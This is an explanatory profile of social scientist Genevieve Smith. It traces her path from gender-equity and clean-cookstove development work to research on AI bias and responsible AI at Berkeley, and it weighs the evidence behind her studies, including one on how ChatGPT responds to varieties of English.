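# Genevieve Smith: from gender equity research to responsible AI at Berkeley

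## How did Genevieve Smith begin her career in gender and development?

Genevieve Smith is a social scientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects women and men differently, chiefly in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold). According to her Stanford University profile, *Genevieve Smith*, she founded the Responsible AI Initiative at the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, completed a doctorate at Oxford in September 2025 and holds a fellowship at Stanford until 2027. Responsible AI means designing, building and using AI systems so that they are safe, fair and trustworthy, though people disagree about what each of those words requires. Bias in AI means systematic differences in how a system performs for, portrays or treats different groups of people.

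Smith graduated summa cum laude from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2011 with her first degree, in international affairs. Before turning to AI, she spent most of the next decade working on girls' leadership courses, women's incomes and, above all, cooking stoves. She still uses the stoves as an example when she explains what worries her about AI.

Her second degree, a Master's in Development Practice from UC Berkeley, is harder to date. Oxford TMCD's *Genevieve Smith*, a profile from her years as a doctoral student, lists the degree without a year. In a podcast interview, Dimagi's *Responsible AI in Global Health*, Smith said she earned it after her early work with the UN Foundation and before a research post at UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. At UN Women she worked on a panel that began in January 2016, so she probably finished the master's around then.

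### Visionaria Peru

In 2012 Smith and Lindsey Ratliff, another Colorado graduate, visited a girls' home near Cusco supported by Peruvian Hearts, a Colorado charity. They asked the girls what help they would need as they got older. Those in the charity's college-preparation programme were qualified for university, but they lacked confidence and felt discriminated against because of their indigenous and often troubled backgrounds. According to CU Boulder's *The visionaries see brighter days in Peru*, by the end of the day Smith and Ratliff had a plan for what became Visionaria Peru, a summer leadership programme for adolescent girls.

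Marika Meertens, an engineering graduate, pitched the plan to younger members of the Boulder Rotary Club, and Abigale Stangl joined soon after. In the core team of three, Smith did the planning, Stangl handled evaluation, and Meertens led the fundraising, which brought in two grants worth $55,000 from The Rotary Foundation. Accounts of who founded the organisation vary. WomenStrong International's *Provoking a Gender ‘Mindshift’ Among Peru’s Teachers* also names Paul Spurzem and Paola Saldivias as founders.

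According to WomenStrong, which later funded Visionaria's work, several of Visionaria's founders had worked on development projects in Peru, including clean cookstove projects, and had seen well-designed projects stall. Families did not take up the recommendations because these were not based on the community's own priorities. The founders started Visionaria so that girls from the area would choose and run the projects instead.

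The training started with a weeklong institute at a hotel in Urubamba, a town in the Sacred Valley, for girls from the countryside and the city. At the end of the week they formed teams. Each team then designed and carried out a project in one of three tracks: improved cookstoves, water and sanitation, or solar lighting. The girls had real control over their projects, but the tracks were already set, and one involved the technology that had failed to catch on before.

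After four years the programme reported that 55 participants had installed 62 cookstoves, sold 61 water filters and 75 solar lanterns, and spoken to 145 students in workshops. It calculated that the work had reached about 1,640 people. Four in five participants said taking part had improved their status in their communities, and all agreed it had made them more able to imagine and create change.

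These are the programme's own counts, and the last two are self-reported by participants. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from them what difference Visionaria made. The girls were getting older and further into their education anyway, and some had other help. Peruvian Hearts also supported one of them, a chemical engineering student featured in the Colorado article, and she credits both organisations. The number of stoves installed also doesn't measure how many families kept cooking with them.

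A later study included a comparison, but for a different version of the programme. In 2017 Visionaria began training secondary school teachers to give a year-long course to boys and girls together. In *Projecting Futures*, Wong Oviedo and Spurzem (2019) compared 12 students and five teachers from the course with 12 students and six teachers outside it. They asked the teachers to take photographs showing where their students might be in five years. Teachers outside the course took photographs representing alcoholism, pregnancy and unskilled jobs. Only one photograph by the teachers in the course showed unskilled work, and the rest showed higher education or values to aim for.

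This is better evidence than a headcount, but it is still thin. The groups were tiny, teachers invited students they expected to stay with the research, and Spurzem had helped found the organisation he was studying. The findings were also mixed. The course's teachers had become more aware of stereotypes about boys and girls but kept reinforcing them in class.

Smith stayed with the organisation for years. CU Boulder's *Genevieve Smith*, an alumni profile from her time at Berkeley's business school, describes her as co-founder and president of the board of Visionaria Network, the American non-profit behind the Peruvian work. Wong Oviedo and Spurzem date the network to 2016, but a 2013 publication already names Smith as its executive director, so it must have existed in some form by then.

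### The clean cooking guide

*Scaling Adoption of Clean Cooking Solutions through Women's Empowerment* (Hart and Smith, 2013) was the first substantial research published under Smith's name. It is an 86-page manual for companies, charities and funders on how to bring women into the business of cleaner stoves and fuels. Corinne Hart, who ran gender programmes at the Global Alliance for Clean Cookstoves, was lead author, and Smith was author and lead researcher. Smith came to the project after managing a cookstove programme in Peru. She had also led research on women in Nepal's clean cooking trade and on gender-based violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

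The Alliance was a partnership of more than 800 governments, companies, UN agencies and charities that wanted 100 million households to adopt cleaner stoves and fuels by 2020. According to the guide, smoke from household cooking was killing nearly four million people a year. Women did most of the cooking and fuel gathering, and could spend up to four hours a day collecting firewood.

The team compared more than 50 reports on gender and energy, reviewed training manuals and looked at how other industries had drawn women into their supply chains. They then interviewed people who ran stove projects and wrote up 20 case studies, looking for projects that had gone well with women in leading roles. This approach is sensible for writing a manual but poor for finding out whether involving women causes success, because it leaves out projects that involved women and failed.

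Hart and Smith organize their argument around the value chain, the steps that take a product from design to sale and repair. A woman will not keep using a stove that does not fit her pots, slows the cooking or changes the taste of the food, however well it performs in the laboratory. Designers should therefore watch women cook, let them try prototypes at home and change the product in response. In production, women who already work in ceramics can make clay stoves or the liners for metal ones.

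According to the guide, customers need loans or flexible repayment to afford a better stove. Women who want to run a stove business need lenders to relax their collateral requirements, and many also need accounting training. Saleswomen can reach households that other sellers cannot, especially where women have trouble getting to a market. Stoves wear out early when their owners don't know how to maintain them, and Hart and Smith argue that women often teach other women maintenance more effectively than men do, particularly in conservative communities.

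Hart and Smith argue both that stove businesses can give women an income and more say over their lives and that women's involvement gets more stoves into use. The second argument is the one likely to persuade a company. But they warn that paid work in these businesses may add to the load of a woman who already cooks, gathers fuel and raises children, and that a project open only to women can cause trouble for them at home. They tell project managers to study who does what in a community before starting, and to have a plan for engaging men.

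EcoZoom, a company that sold stoves in 18 developing countries, is one case of the design advice in practice. It studied how people in a market cooked, built a prototype in the laboratory, tested it with cooks, modified it and only then sent drawings to the factory. For its Zoom Jet charcoal stove, the company ran a 12-month pilot with more than 230 women in six countries, which included 22 focus groups, 14 controlled cooking tests and two in-home trials.

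The cooks liked the stove's modern look, its speed and the small amount of charcoal it burned. They disliked the handles, which were too weak to carry the stove's weight and the wrong shape for shaking it during cooking. They also found it hard to clear out the ash. EcoZoom's team then visited cooks in Nairobi, watched them use the prototype, drew changes on the spot and made samples for them to test. The new version had solid handles with silicone grips that stayed cool, and a removable tray that let a cook empty the ash without lifting the pot off the fire.

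Women who had received a free stove may have been reluctant to criticise it. Peninah Nabwire, a Kenyan mother of eight who took part in the pilot and held a focus group in her home, kept her stove in return for her help. In an interview printed in the same guide, Vahid Jahangiri of the International Lifeline Fund warns that people in refugee camps may say yes to everything because they fear missing out on something if they criticise. To guard against this, EcoZoom's staff told cooks that there were no wrong answers, asked the same thing in different ways and had someone the community trusted lead the discussion. The complaints about the handles suggest that these steps worked, at least in part.

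According to the guide, Nabwire's stove was 54 percent more efficient than her traditional one and cut cooking time by 7 percent. The guide gives no figure for the prototype before the women's changes, so it doesn't show how much their advice added.

Six years later, *Women's Energy Entrepreneurship* (Shankar, Elam and Glinski, 2019) reviewed the evidence for the business side of the argument, drawing on a search of 15 databases for work published between 1998 and 2018. It found signs that energy businesses benefit the women who run them, but only limited data on whether approaches centred on women widen access to clean energy. The claim that women sellers bring clean energy to more households was therefore reasonable but still mostly unproven in 2019. The reviewers had reason to be sympathetic to it, since Anita Shankar had contributed expert advice to the 2013 guide and Allie Glinski worked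 at the International Center for Research on Women, where Smith also worked.

### UN Women and the International Center for Research on Women

After her master's, Smith became a researcher at UN Women, where she worked on women's economic empowerment and digital inclusion, meaning whether people can access and use phones and the internet. Her profiles link this job to the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Women's Economic Empowerment. Ban Ki-moon announced the panel on 21 January 2016, and UN Women hosted its secretariat. *Statement by UN Women Executive Director Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka* gives the panel's purpose as improving economic outcomes for women and promoting their leadership in economic growth.

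The panel produced two reports and toolkits for seven "drivers" of change (UN Women, *UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Women's Economic Empowerment*). The second report came out in March 2017 (UN Women, *Final report of the UN High-Level Panel on Women's Economic Empowerment*, 2017). Smith therefore most likely contributed to the panel's work in 2016 and 2017. Her profiles do not credit her with any particular panel publication.

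She then spent what she calls "a couple years" in Washington at the International Center for Research on Women (ICRW), a research institute that works on gender equity and poverty. She describes her job there broadly, as research on inclusive technology and economic empowerment. In the acknowledgements of *Projecting Futures*, from April 2019, Wong Oviedo and Spurzem thank "Genevieve Smith (ICRW)" for technical advice, which helps date her time there. Around that time she returned to Berkeley to direct research at the business school's Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership, where she turned to AI.

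Profiles tend to overstate the length of this period slightly. Stanford University credits her with more than a decade at UN Women, the UN Foundation and ICRW before her doctoral work, but she returned to Berkeley only about eight years after graduating in 2011. Women's Forum's *Genevieve Smith*, a speaker biography from her business school years, gives "over a decade" for all her work on equity and inclusion, which fits the dates better.

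### From cookstoves to AI

In the interview with Dimagi, a company that makes software for frontline health workers, Smith connected her work in development with her work on AI. Dimagi's chief executive, Jonathan Jackson, recalled that in the early days of digital health, organisations ran one pilot after another of tools that nobody was going to use at scale. Smith said it reminded her of clean cooking in the 1970s, when stoves were "helicoptered in from labs in the west" with little adaptation to the people who would cook on them, and many went unused. She thinks development organisations have since become better at asking what communities need. But she fears that excitement over AI will undo some of that progress, with organisations adopting a model because funders want AI and relying on the label "AI for good" instead of checking whether the tool suits the people it is for. She said they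 should first ask whether AI is the best way to solve the problem.

Randomised trials support her account of the stoves fairly well. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, summarised eight trials of stoves meant to cut smoke or fuel use. In five, the stoves had little effect on the outcomes measured. In most of the trials, people kept using their old stove, rarely used the new one and soon gave it up. Several of the new stoves were poorly suited to local cooking. In two trials, the stoves fitted people's habits better, and people used them heavily and saved a lot of fuel.

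Besides the problem of fit, the price put some buyers off and the technology fell short. Kirk Smith, a public health scientist at Berkeley, told Scroll.in that no biomass stove in the world was clean enough for him to want a pregnant daughter using it. Even the Darfur stove in the 2013 guide, which went through more than 14 versions developed closely with the women who would use it, had not fully replaced the alternatives. Every household in the project's surveys used it, but only 44 percent used only that stove.

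The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a cook can stop using a stove she dislikes, but a loan applicant can't opt out of a lender's algorithm. Anyone who visits the cook's kitchen will also see that the project has failed, whereas a lender may use an unsuitable algorithm for years without noticing the problem.

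## What did she do at Berkeley's business school, and with whom?

Around 2019 Smith joined the Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business. Kellie McElhaney, a Haas lecturer, launched the Center in November 2017 to educate "equity fluent leaders". ExpertFile's *Kellie A. McElhaney* describes them as people who value different lived experiences and use their power to remove barriers. The Center was first called the Center for Gender, Equity & Leadership, according to *Spotlight On*, a Stacy Blackman Consulting article about the opening. McElhaney had argued for years that companies risk their profits when they treat men and women unequally or fail to diversify their leadership.

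The Center runs courses, gives grants to researchers and works with companies. It also publishes playbooks, guides that turn research into steps for managers. Smith had probably worked with McElhaney before she took the job, since Coursalytics' *Kellie McElhaney* lists a 2017 teaching case they wrote together on the pay gap at Gap Inc.

In her interview with Dimagi, Smith said she became the Center's research director and set a research agenda focused on bias in AI. But a Women's Forum biography, probably from 2020, lists her as associate director, as do undated profiles from CU Boulder and Oxford. The best evidence is the staff list in the Center's *Philanthropic Impact Update 2022*, which also lists her as associate director, so "research director" may describe her work rather than her formal title.

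Her departure date is less clear, but she probably left the Center between late 2022 and early 2024, though she went on teaching at Haas. A spring 2024 article about her teaching, Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Ethics Of Responsible AI*, lists her posts at length and includes none at the Center. The Center's *Philanthropic Impact Update 2023* doesn't mention her either, but it has no staff list.

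### The playbook on bias

Smith did most of her AI work at the Center with Ishita Rustagi, an analyst there. In 2020 they published *Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a playbook that explains to business leaders why AI systems are biased and sets out seven "strategic plays" for dealing with the bias. They interviewed experts for it, including the director of AI Ethics Lab, according to the lab's *Contribution*.

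The playbook makes a commercial argument, much as the clean cooking guide did. According to *Mitigating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, it opens with a forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030. Smith and Rustagi then warn that bias could reduce this gain, because inaccurate or discriminatory results damage a company's reputation and people's trust in it.

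The forecast covers everything AI might contribute, so it doesn't show how much fairer systems would add. The point about reputation also depends on someone noticing the bias. A rejected job applicant rarely knows how the software ranked the other candidates, so the employer may face no consequences. Smith has since acknowledged a trade-off, telling Poets&Quants for Undergrads that "ethics can require slowing down".

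Smith and Rustagi wrote *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist*, a 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In it, they trace bias in AI systems to the people who build them, who decide what data to collect, how to label it and what the algorithm should learn.

Some bias comes from gaps in the data. About 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone, so phone data contained less about women. Complete and accurate data can also produce bias. If lenders gave women lower credit limits in the past, an algorithm that learns from those records will give women lower limits too. Labels can also distort the data, for example when a dataset sorts everyone into male or female.

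Developers add bias at the design stage when they choose which facts about a person the system considers. A fact that seems unrelated to gender may still disadvantage women. Once a system is in use, its results can become part of the data it learns from. Translation software, for instance, has translated "the doctor" as masculine and "the nurse" as feminine in Spanish. People publish such translations online, where later versions of the software may learn from them.

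Smith and Rustagi give an example from hiring: Gild, a company whose software ranked candidates for programming jobs. Besides CVs, Gild looked at how much time candidates spent sharing and developing code on sites such as GitHub. Women tend to do more unpaid care work, which leaves them less time for this. Some also use male identities on these sites to avoid harassment, so the software may not credit them with their own work. Smith and Rustagi conclude that Gild's algorithm systematically ranked women below men. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no figures for the gap.

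They recommend, among other things, that companies work with gender experts to look for an algorithm's likely effects on women and men, and then audit it. At a company like Gild, the experts might start by asking who has spare time to post code. The auditors could then run the ranking on men and women of similar ability. If the women ranked lower, they could remove the GitHub measure and run it again to see whether the gap closed. Deleting the candidates' gender from the data would not be enough, because the hours on GitHub would still be a proxy for it.

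The difficult step for auditors is deciding which candidates have similar ability, because the company's own record of whom it hired and promoted may also be biased. Smith gave Poets&Quants for Undergrads the example of a large technology firm whose leaders are mostly men. If the firm trains a system on its existing staff, the system learns to favour men when it reviews new applications. Adding more data from the same firm would not help, since that data would accurately show mostly male leaders too.

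In the article, Smith and Rustagi also ask companies to build more diverse teams, document what is in their datasets and models, and include women on AI ethics boards. They want people from marginalised groups to take part in developing the systems, and suggest that developers could learn from the field of cleaner cooking how to involve them. They give charities similar advice, such as checking an AI system for gender bias before using it, even one built to do good.

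According to the OECD summary, the obstacles to all this include a lack of accountability, little regulation or practical guidance, and outdated training for data scientists. Several of these are beyond the control of a single manager, the playbook's main reader, who can commission an audit but can't do much about what universities teach.

### The tracker of biased systems

To go with the playbook, Rustagi and Smith developed the Center's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a public spreadsheet of documented cases of biased AI systems, meaning systems that produce incorrect or discriminatory results for certain groups of people. Each entry has a description and a link to more information, and users can search by industry, identity of the people affected and type of source, such as a peer-reviewed article or investigative journalism. Anyone can suggest a case through an online form, and the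 Center's staff decide whether to add it.

In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Smith and Rustagi analysed about 133 biased systems dating from 1988 to 2021. They found gender bias in 59 (about 44 percent of the total) and both gender and racial bias in 34 (about 26 percent of the total). More than half of the systems with gender bias therefore also had racial bias, which supports looking at the two together. They cite the Gender Shades project, which found that commercial facial analysis systems misclassified 35 percent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. An audit that compared results only by gender or only by skin tone would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

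The 44 percent is a share of AI systems that someone had already found to be biased, so it isn't the chance that an AI system is biased against women. Smith and Rustagi didn't count the systems that passed a test or the far larger number that nobody had tested.

Even among biased systems, the 44 percent figure may overstate or understate how common gender bias is. Researchers and journalists can test a public translation tool or a facial analysis product from outside much more easily than a bank's lending model. They also find the kinds of bias they look for, so if more of them study gender than disability, gender will take up more of the list. A growing number of cases may also just mean that more people are checking. To find out how common bias is, someone would need to test a random sample of the systems in use, all in the same way.

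The tracker is more useful for its stated purpose of helping managers find cases from their own industry and see what went wrong. A bank considering a credit model can learn from another lender's mistake without knowing how common bias is.

The article's figures on harm are also unreliable as a description of gender-biased systems. Smith and Rustagi write that 70 percent of the 59 systems with gender bias gave women and non-binary people a lower quality of service, and that 61.5 percent allocated resources, information or opportunities unfairly. But 61.5 percent of 59 is about 36.3 systems, and none of the six percentages they give for kinds of harm matches a whole number of systems out of 59. All six match a whole number out of 117, so Smith and Rustagi probably calculated them from another set of cases, perhaps an earlier version of the full tracker.

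### Language and AI

Smith and Rustagi also wrote *To The Point* (2020), a guide to inclusive language at work, with Alicia Sheares and Julia Nee. University of Illinois Springfield's *Advancing Language for Racial Equity and Inclusion* (2024) includes an exercise credited to the guide. Staff write down how they want "to be" when they use language, for instance precise, respectful and open to changing their minds, and return to the list every quarter. The exercise includes a warning against treating better language as a checklist to complete.

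Around the same time, Smith was working with Google on anti-Black racism in language and AI, according to her CU Boulder profile, which doesn't describe the results. Google later supported an interactive version of the Center's language guidance, released in 2023 for English speakers around the world. In 2022, the Center also ran pilot workshops for Meta's product teams on how language relates to power and how to reduce harmful language among users.

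The four researchers applied these ideas to AI in a commentary in the journal *Big Data & Society*. *Hey Siri, can you hear me now* (Nee, Smith and colleagues, 2022) summarises the commentary's argument and defines linguistic justice as equal access to social, political and economic life for everyone, whatever languages or dialects they use. AI tools that process language can fall short of this in two ways. A tool trained on too little of a group's speech or writing may work poorly for that group. A tool may also infer a person's race or gender from their language, and a company may then use that guess to decide who gets a service or a job.

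Nee and colleagues propose nine actions for researchers, developers and business leaders. These include working with language communities in ways that give those communities real influence, and having people who know a language variety label its data. Their two aims are in some tension, because developers need more examples of a dialect to make a tool work better for its speakers, but the same examples could make the tool better at recognising who those speakers are. Better data therefore has to come with limits on how companies may use it.

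The commentary makes an argument and doesn't measure how badly any tool performs. Smith and Rustagi presented its ideas at a workshop for the 2022 FAccT conference, a major meeting on fairness in AI, and drew up an action plan with the participants. Both then worked on *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which tests how ChatGPT responds to different dialects.

That paper, from June 2024, gives Rustagi's affiliation as UC Berkeley but not her job. Her last confirmed post is senior analyst at the Center, listed in its 2022 report.

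### Management cases and teaching

Business schools teach much of their material through cases, which describe a real company facing a decision for students to discuss. Smith wrote several with McElhaney. One is about how companies can address the causes of workplace inequality instead of only responding to complaints after #MeToo. The World Economic Forum says in its profile of Smith that her cases have won awards or nominations, but doesn't name them.

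Her main case on AI, *Responsible AI* (McElhaney et al., 2022), is about Google. She wrote it with McElhaney, Rustagi and Olaf Groth. It starts with chief executive Sundar Pichai's announcement in 2017 that Google would be an "AI first" company. It then describes how Google adopted its AI principles, the structures it created to apply them and the part that rank-and-file employees played. Students then have to consider a real problem that Google faced in putting the principles into practice.

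The Center's 2023 report lists Google among five partner organisations, along with Meta and BlackRock. The partnership may have made it easier for the Center to learn how Google works, but it also gave the Center a reason to be gentle. The case's published summary credits Google with "much progress" and says it still struggles to put its principles into practice.

In spring 2024 Smith used the case in a new undergraduate course at Haas, Responsible AI Innovation and Management. Before the discussion she showed a clip from the comedy *Silicon Valley* in which a former chief executive invents a voluntary ethics pledge so that technology companies can avoid regulation. According to Poets&Quants for Undergrads, her students were similarly sceptical about Google's principles and asked what would happen when those principles conflicted with business priorities.

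The course enrolled 54 students and had a full waiting list. Several MBA students asked to take it for credit but couldn't, so some sat in anyway. The students covered bias, privacy, the environment and the future of work. In one assignment they asked ChatGPT what biases it has and why, and then criticised its answers. The criticism matters because a chatbot can describe its own biases fluently but wrongly. At the end, each student wrote a personal strategy for using AI, and groups wrote one for a real or invented company.

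Smith taught much of the course through debates and assigned students their positions. Hunter Esqueda, a third-year student, had liked the idea of allowing only a few licensed companies to develop advanced AI. During a debate on regulation, a classmate pointed out that this could shut out underrepresented communities. Esqueda came to see arguments on both sides, but still wanted clear limits on how companies use AI, including a right to appeal to a human in sensitive areas such as credit scoring.

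The Center's *Philanthropic Impact Update 2024* lists the course as affiliated with the Center. The 2025 update doesn't mention the course and gives much more space to women's sports, though McElhaney still runs the Center. Smith has continued to teach at Haas during her Stanford fellowship, according to Tech Policy Press. She told Dimagi that she now teaches undergraduates, graduate students and executives.

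Sohan Dhanesh, a final-year student in the course, described identical twin brothers with very similar backgrounds who applied for the same credit card. The company approved one and rejected the other. Smith had opened the 2021 article with a similar story. In 2019 she and her husband applied for the same card, and she received a limit of almost half his, although they had the same income, expenses and debt and her credit score was slightly better. She presents this as an example of gender bias, and it may have been. But the twins were both men, so a lender can also treat similar applicants very differently for other reasons. Researchers would have to compare many similar applicants to tell whether a lender treats women worse.

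## What is the Responsible AI Initiative, and what has it found?

The Responsible AI Initiative is a research group that Smith founded at the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR) before she finished her Oxford doctorate. She told Dimagi that too few researchers from different disciplines were working together on the risks of AI, and she wanted to bring them together, often on global questions. She groups the risks under fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The Initiative works with technology companies, and Google has funded much of its research on how companies use AI.

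The initiative existed in some form by spring 2024, when Poets&Quants for Undergrads called Smith founding co-director of the "Responsible & Equitable AI Initiative". It had its present name by June 2025, and Smith (2025) gave her title as founding director in *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use*. An undated Cambridge profile, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Dr Genevieve Smith*, lists the same title alongside her Stanford fellowship.

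Her research on language combined several disciplines. The team used linguists' descriptions of dialects to decide what to look for in ChatGPT's replies, computer scientists helped run the tests, and a survey collected native speakers' opinions. The language papers list the authors' universities but not the Initiative, whose name appears on two playbooks for companies.

### How ChatGPT responds to ten kinds of English

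Fleisig and colleagues wrote in a 2024 summary of their research that only 15 percent of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. More than a billion people speak varieties such as Indian, Nigerian or African American English. Their full study, published at a computational linguistics conference in November 2024, covers ten varieties of English. Two of them, Standard American and Standard British English, are standard varieties, which schools, media and institutions treat as correct. The other eight are African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English.

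For each variety, Fleisig and colleagues took about 50 informal messages by native speakers from collections of letters, text messages and social media posts. The messages were about everyday matters, such as how the writer was doing or where to travel. The team sent them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and told it to reply. Two reviewers checked every message and reply for ten features typical of the variety. Kenyan English, for example, can leave out "a" or "the", as in "All I wish you is happy stay". The reviewers found this feature in 19 Kenyan messages but only one reply.

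The replies kept 78 percent of the features of Standard American English and 72 percent of those of Standard British English. They kept 10 to 16 percent for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and 2 to 4 percent for the other five varieties. Spelling also became more American. About 45 percent of the British messages had distinctively British spelling, but only about 5 percent of the replies to them did.

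Most of the features counted in the 78 percent are ordinary grammar that American and British English share, such as the "s" in "that helps". The model would probably have used them anyway, so the figure doesn't show that it was adapting to American writers. The lowest rates are based on very few cases. For Irish English, the reviewers counted 26 features in the messages and one in the replies. Still, GPT-3.5 clearly answered nearly everyone in standard English.

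Varieties from places with larger populations tended to keep more of their features. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the model's training data included more of these varieties, but they had no direct measure of this and used population as a rough substitute.

Many people would be happy with a reply in standard English, so the team also asked native speakers to rate the replies. It recruited at least 11 speakers of each variety through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each person read 12 messages in their own variety, along with the replies. Six replies came from GPT-3.5 with no instruction about style, three from GPT-3.5 with an instruction to match the writer's style, and three from the newer GPT-4 with the same instruction. The speakers scored the replies from one to five on nine qualities, which gave the team 879 rated examples.

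Compared with its replies to the two standard varieties, GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight others scored 19 percent worse for stereotyping, 25 percent worse for demeaning content, 9 percent worse for comprehension and 15 percent worse for condescension. These percentages compare average scores, not the share of replies with each problem. If replies to standard English averaged 2 out of 5 for stereotyping, a 19 percent gap would put the others at about 2.4.

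All four gaps are statistically significant, but GPT-3.5's treatment of dialect may not explain all of them. Because people rated only replies to their own variety, Jamaican speakers may have used the scale more strictly than Americans did. The American and British messages came from Reddit, while most of the others came from letters, and the model may answer a letter differently. Most raters also lived in Europe or North America, which means many speakers of varieties such as Nigerian English were living abroad when they rated the replies. Researchers could test the effect of dialect more cleanly by writing the same message in two varieties and having people who speak both rate the replies without knowing which message each one answered.

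African American English was an exception on stereotyping, as replies to it scored no worse than replies to standard English. Replies to varieties other than Standard American English scored about 10 percent higher for respect.

Telling GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style increased stereotyping in its replies by 9 percent and reduced comprehension by 6 percent across all ten varieties. GPT-4's imitations scored 10 percent better than GPT-3.5's for comprehension but 18 percent worse for stereotyping. One Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", but a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me".

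With GPT-4, the gap in stereotyping between standard and other varieties narrowed, but only because stereotyping increased more in imitations of American and British writers than in imitations of others. The team tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so the four main gaps apply only to GPT-3.5.

OpenAI has since replaced both models with much more capable ones. GPT-4's progress on comprehension suggests that this gap may have shrunk. There is less reason to expect that stereotyping has decreased, because it increased from one model to the next. The 2024 percentages don't describe ChatGPT today, and researchers would need to repeat the ratings with current models.

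### Should a chatbot reply in the user's dialect?

Four of the researchers took up this question in a later paper, *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the linguistic concept of standard language ideology, the belief that some forms of a language are better or more correct than others. Linguists reject this belief because dialects such as African American English have consistent and complex grammars of their own.

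Smith and colleagues argue that AI systems spread this belief. About 60 percent of the text on the internet is in English, though only 17 percent of people speak it, and the filters that developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of non-standard English. Models then treat standard American English as normal. People who get worse answers in their own dialect have a reason to switch to the standard one, a change Smith and colleagues call "digital code switching". And since people tend to trust computers, they may take a chatbot's English as the correct kind.

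A developer can't solve this just by making the chatbot copy its users. A copy may be a caricature, as some of the native speakers complained. Even an accurate copy can be a problem when outsiders use it. Smith and colleagues mention Russian misinformation bots that posed as Black people online, and a "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT that often produces African American English and presents it as young people's slang. But if a chatbot writes only standard English, a Jamaican who wants a reply in Jamaican English can't get one. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct for every user, and that a few companies now choose for everyone.

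One compromise would be to reply in standard English unless the user asks for another dialect. Smith and colleagues cite 2025 research by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used standard English, so many users might never ask. The model would still need to write the dialect well for those who did, and people who don't speak the dialect could ask for it too.

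Understanding a dialect is a simpler goal, because a model can understand Jamaican English without trying to write it. But a model that understands a community's dialect could also help outsiders monitor that community.

The paper also considers the case for a common standard, which can help people understand each other and make schools and governments easier to run. It argues that these benefits have been uneven and have often come at the expense of people who speak differently. AI could also reduce the need for a common standard by translating between varieties.

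They want developers to test for dialect bias, as they would for racial or gender bias, and publish the results. This is the easiest of their recommendations to act on, since the 2024 study already provides a method. They also want companies to share decisions and profits with the communities whose language they use, and funders to help communities build their own tools.

One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned non-profit in New Zealand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which Māori speakers recorded more than 300 hours of audio, and it used the recordings to build speech recognition for their language. They contrast this with Iceland, where a local company gathered 40 volunteers to train GPT-4 in Icelandic as part of a government partnership with OpenAI. The model got better at Icelandic, but it is unclear whether Icelandic speakers share in the money OpenAI makes from it.

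However, building speech recognition for one language is a much smaller job than building a general chatbot. A community that wants a chatbot may still have to build on a large company's model, and then it needs bargaining power that Iceland may have lacked.

The paper draws on earlier studies and theory and includes no new tests. Its evidence on English around the world comes mainly from the 2024 study, though the percentages differ slightly, apparently because they come from another draft. Its warnings about how chatbots will change people's attitudes to their own speech are predictions, based partly on what happens to Black students in American schools that insist on standard English.

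### Product managers and responsible AI

Product managers coordinate the teams that build a product. Earlier research portrayed them as the "gatekeepers" of decisions about whether to test for this kind of bias, but much of it relied on what engineers and ethics staff said about them. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) asked product managers themselves. The final version of the paper appeared at the FAccT conference in June 2026.

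The team interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management in several countries. Only 49 percent of respondents described their role as product manager. The others worked in product marketing, design, engineering or other jobs, so the survey covers a broader group than the title suggests.

About 77 percent of those surveyed said they or their team found it unclear what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Some managers at large companies assumed another team had already dealt with it. One, whom the researchers call Peter, assumed the tools he used had been approved. "I'm just trusting my colleagues," he said. Another said promotions depended on shipping products, which discourages people from holding a product back. Smith reports in her 2025 article that only 19 percent of those surveyed had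 any incentive to use generative AI responsibly.

Still, about 80 percent reported at least one responsible practice, most commonly protecting private data (47 percent). Far fewer had audited an AI tool (25 percent) or tried to make one fail to find its weaknesses (14 percent). Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the resources each practice requires. A manager can keep customer data out of a chatbot without asking anyone, but an audit takes money, trained people and approval from above.

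Smith and colleagues conclude that product managers act more as "guardrails" who uphold rules set by their superiors than as gatekeepers who make the rules. This fits the survey, but the managers also had an interest in describing themselves this way, because it places responsibility on their superiors. They acknowledge that if engineers point to product managers and product managers point to their bosses, it is hard to say who is responsible. Smith hadn't fully settled on the new description by June 2025, when she still called product managers "critical decision-making gatekeepers" in her article.

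All eight practices in the survey were more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI or the company had principles or policies on it. According to the paper's abstract, such conditions made some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". That figure compares testing for weaknesses at companies with and without a policy on generative AI, and it overstates the effect because it is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 5 percent of people at companies without a policy did such testing, multiplying their odds by 14.4 would give a probability of about 43 percent, which is less than nine times as high.

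The policy may not have caused the testing either. A company that already worries about AI is likely to both write a policy and pay for tests. The researchers adjusted for company size and industry, but not for this prior concern.

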